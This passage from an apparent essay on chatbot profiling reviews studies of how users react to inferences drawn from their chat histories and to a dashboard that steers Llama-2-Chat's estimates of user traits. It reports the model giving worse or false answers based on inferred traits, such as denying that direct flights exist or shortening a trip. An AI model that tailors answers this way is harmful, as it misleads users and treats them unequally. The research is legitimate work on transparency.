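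Other methods ask a model to review its own answer for stereotypes. That could catch a sentence such as "women prefer safe investments", but not an answer that never mentions shares, because cautious advice looks normal on its own. Detecting the omission requires comparing the answer with a second one, written for a neutral version of the question, which roughly doubles the computation.

### What people want to do with stored inferences

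Current chatbots let users delete memories or turn memory off. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Park and colleagues (2026) asked what else people might want. They built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, draws inferences from it, and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves. Each participant chose about half of the inferences they rated, and the tool added others that it had scored as sensitive.

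Participants were generally comfortable with the inferences, rating their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort averaged 4.8 for inferences that were neither intrusive nor surprising and 1.7 for those that were both. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered wrong, but also with 15 they considered right.

Their comfort also varied with who would use an inference and for what purpose. Average comfort was 3.75 when ChatGPT's provider used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. The questions always paired each recipient with one purpose, so these figures can't separate discomfort with the recipient from discomfort with the purpose. Still, the gap between the provider and advertisers matches the difference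 between cases 3 and 4.

Participants wanted to correct or withdraw inferences that were wrong, restrict who could use those that were true but private, and let those drawn from a single task expire. The nurse might want to say that "anxious about money" was never true, keep it from advertisers, or have it disappear once she has sorted out her savings. An on-off switch for memory doesn't offer these options separately.

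Monteiro and colleagues also argue that sharing less with a chatbot can't fully solve the problem, because people have to describe their circumstances to get help and don't intend every detail to be used as evidence for a lasting profile. Users would soon tire of approving every inference, and the researchers leave open how to balance control against effort. The study's sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' tool, not from ChatGPT itself.

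### A dashboard for the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, displayed their probes' estimates of user traits beside the chat window and let users change them. If someone sets gender to "male", the software steers Llama-2-Chat-13B toward treating the user as male and generates the answer again.

The researchers first tested the steering on 30 questions per trait, chosen because the answers might depend on that trait. They steered the model in opposite directions, and GPT-4 matched the answers to the right traits in 93% to 100% of cases. Some effects were worrying, such as a change in the model's answer to a user who asked about travelling to Hawaii. The answer at first included both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers steered the model towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that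 there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people then used the system to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the dashboard's estimates of their age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, the estimates were correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates, rating this 6.1 out of 7, and they rated the controls almost as highly. Five were uncomfortable seeing what the system had inferred, and seven worried about privacy.

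The controls helped people find bias that they could not have seen in a single answer. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and got a plan for eight days. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it made her sad. Even a wrong estimate could be informative. One man learned that the dashboard had classified him as female, which fitted the dresses the chatbot kept suggesting. The study shows that such a dashboard can be useful, but it had 19 mostly academic participants and used an old model, so it does not show how the general public would react or how well the dashboard would work in a current chatbot.

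Correcting a wrong guess can create new problems for the user. If the dashboard wrongly shows a user as wealthy, the obvious way to get cheaper suggestions is to select "lower" socioeconomic status. One participant remarked that this might be uncomfortable for someone who really is poor. The correction also replaces the company's wrong guess with accurate information. A correction about religion or sexual orientation would itself be sensitive data.

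A user could reject the guess without supplying the truth. The dashboard lets people do this by setting an estimate to 0%, but when there are only two options, ruling out one more or less reveals the other. The failed attempt to steer towards "no information" also suggests that a model may not return to neutral just because the user asks it to. The nurse can delete a stored note without explaining what was wrong with it. In conversation, she can often state the fact that matters for the answer instead of the trait. A chatbot can judge suitable investments better from "I could leave the money alone for nine years, even if it lost a third of its value" than from her age and sex, and the statement reveals less about who she is.

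The controls that matter most to a company trying to avoid profiling depend on how courts read "evaluate". Under the influence reading, the company has to stop predicted traits from changing answers, so removal, training on matched pairs and comparison with a neutral answer matter most, and an instruction that often fails helps little. Under the aim reading, the company's purpose in building the system matters more, so dropping a memory field for personality would count for more than editing activations. An instruction not to guess would be evidence in the company's favour, at least until its own tests showed that the instruction didn't work. Under the verdict reading, the most useful controls prevent, delete or expire written assessments. A dashboard, like any probe that a company runs on identifiable users, would make profiling harder to deny under the aim and verdict readings, even though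 seeing the dashboard may benefit the user.
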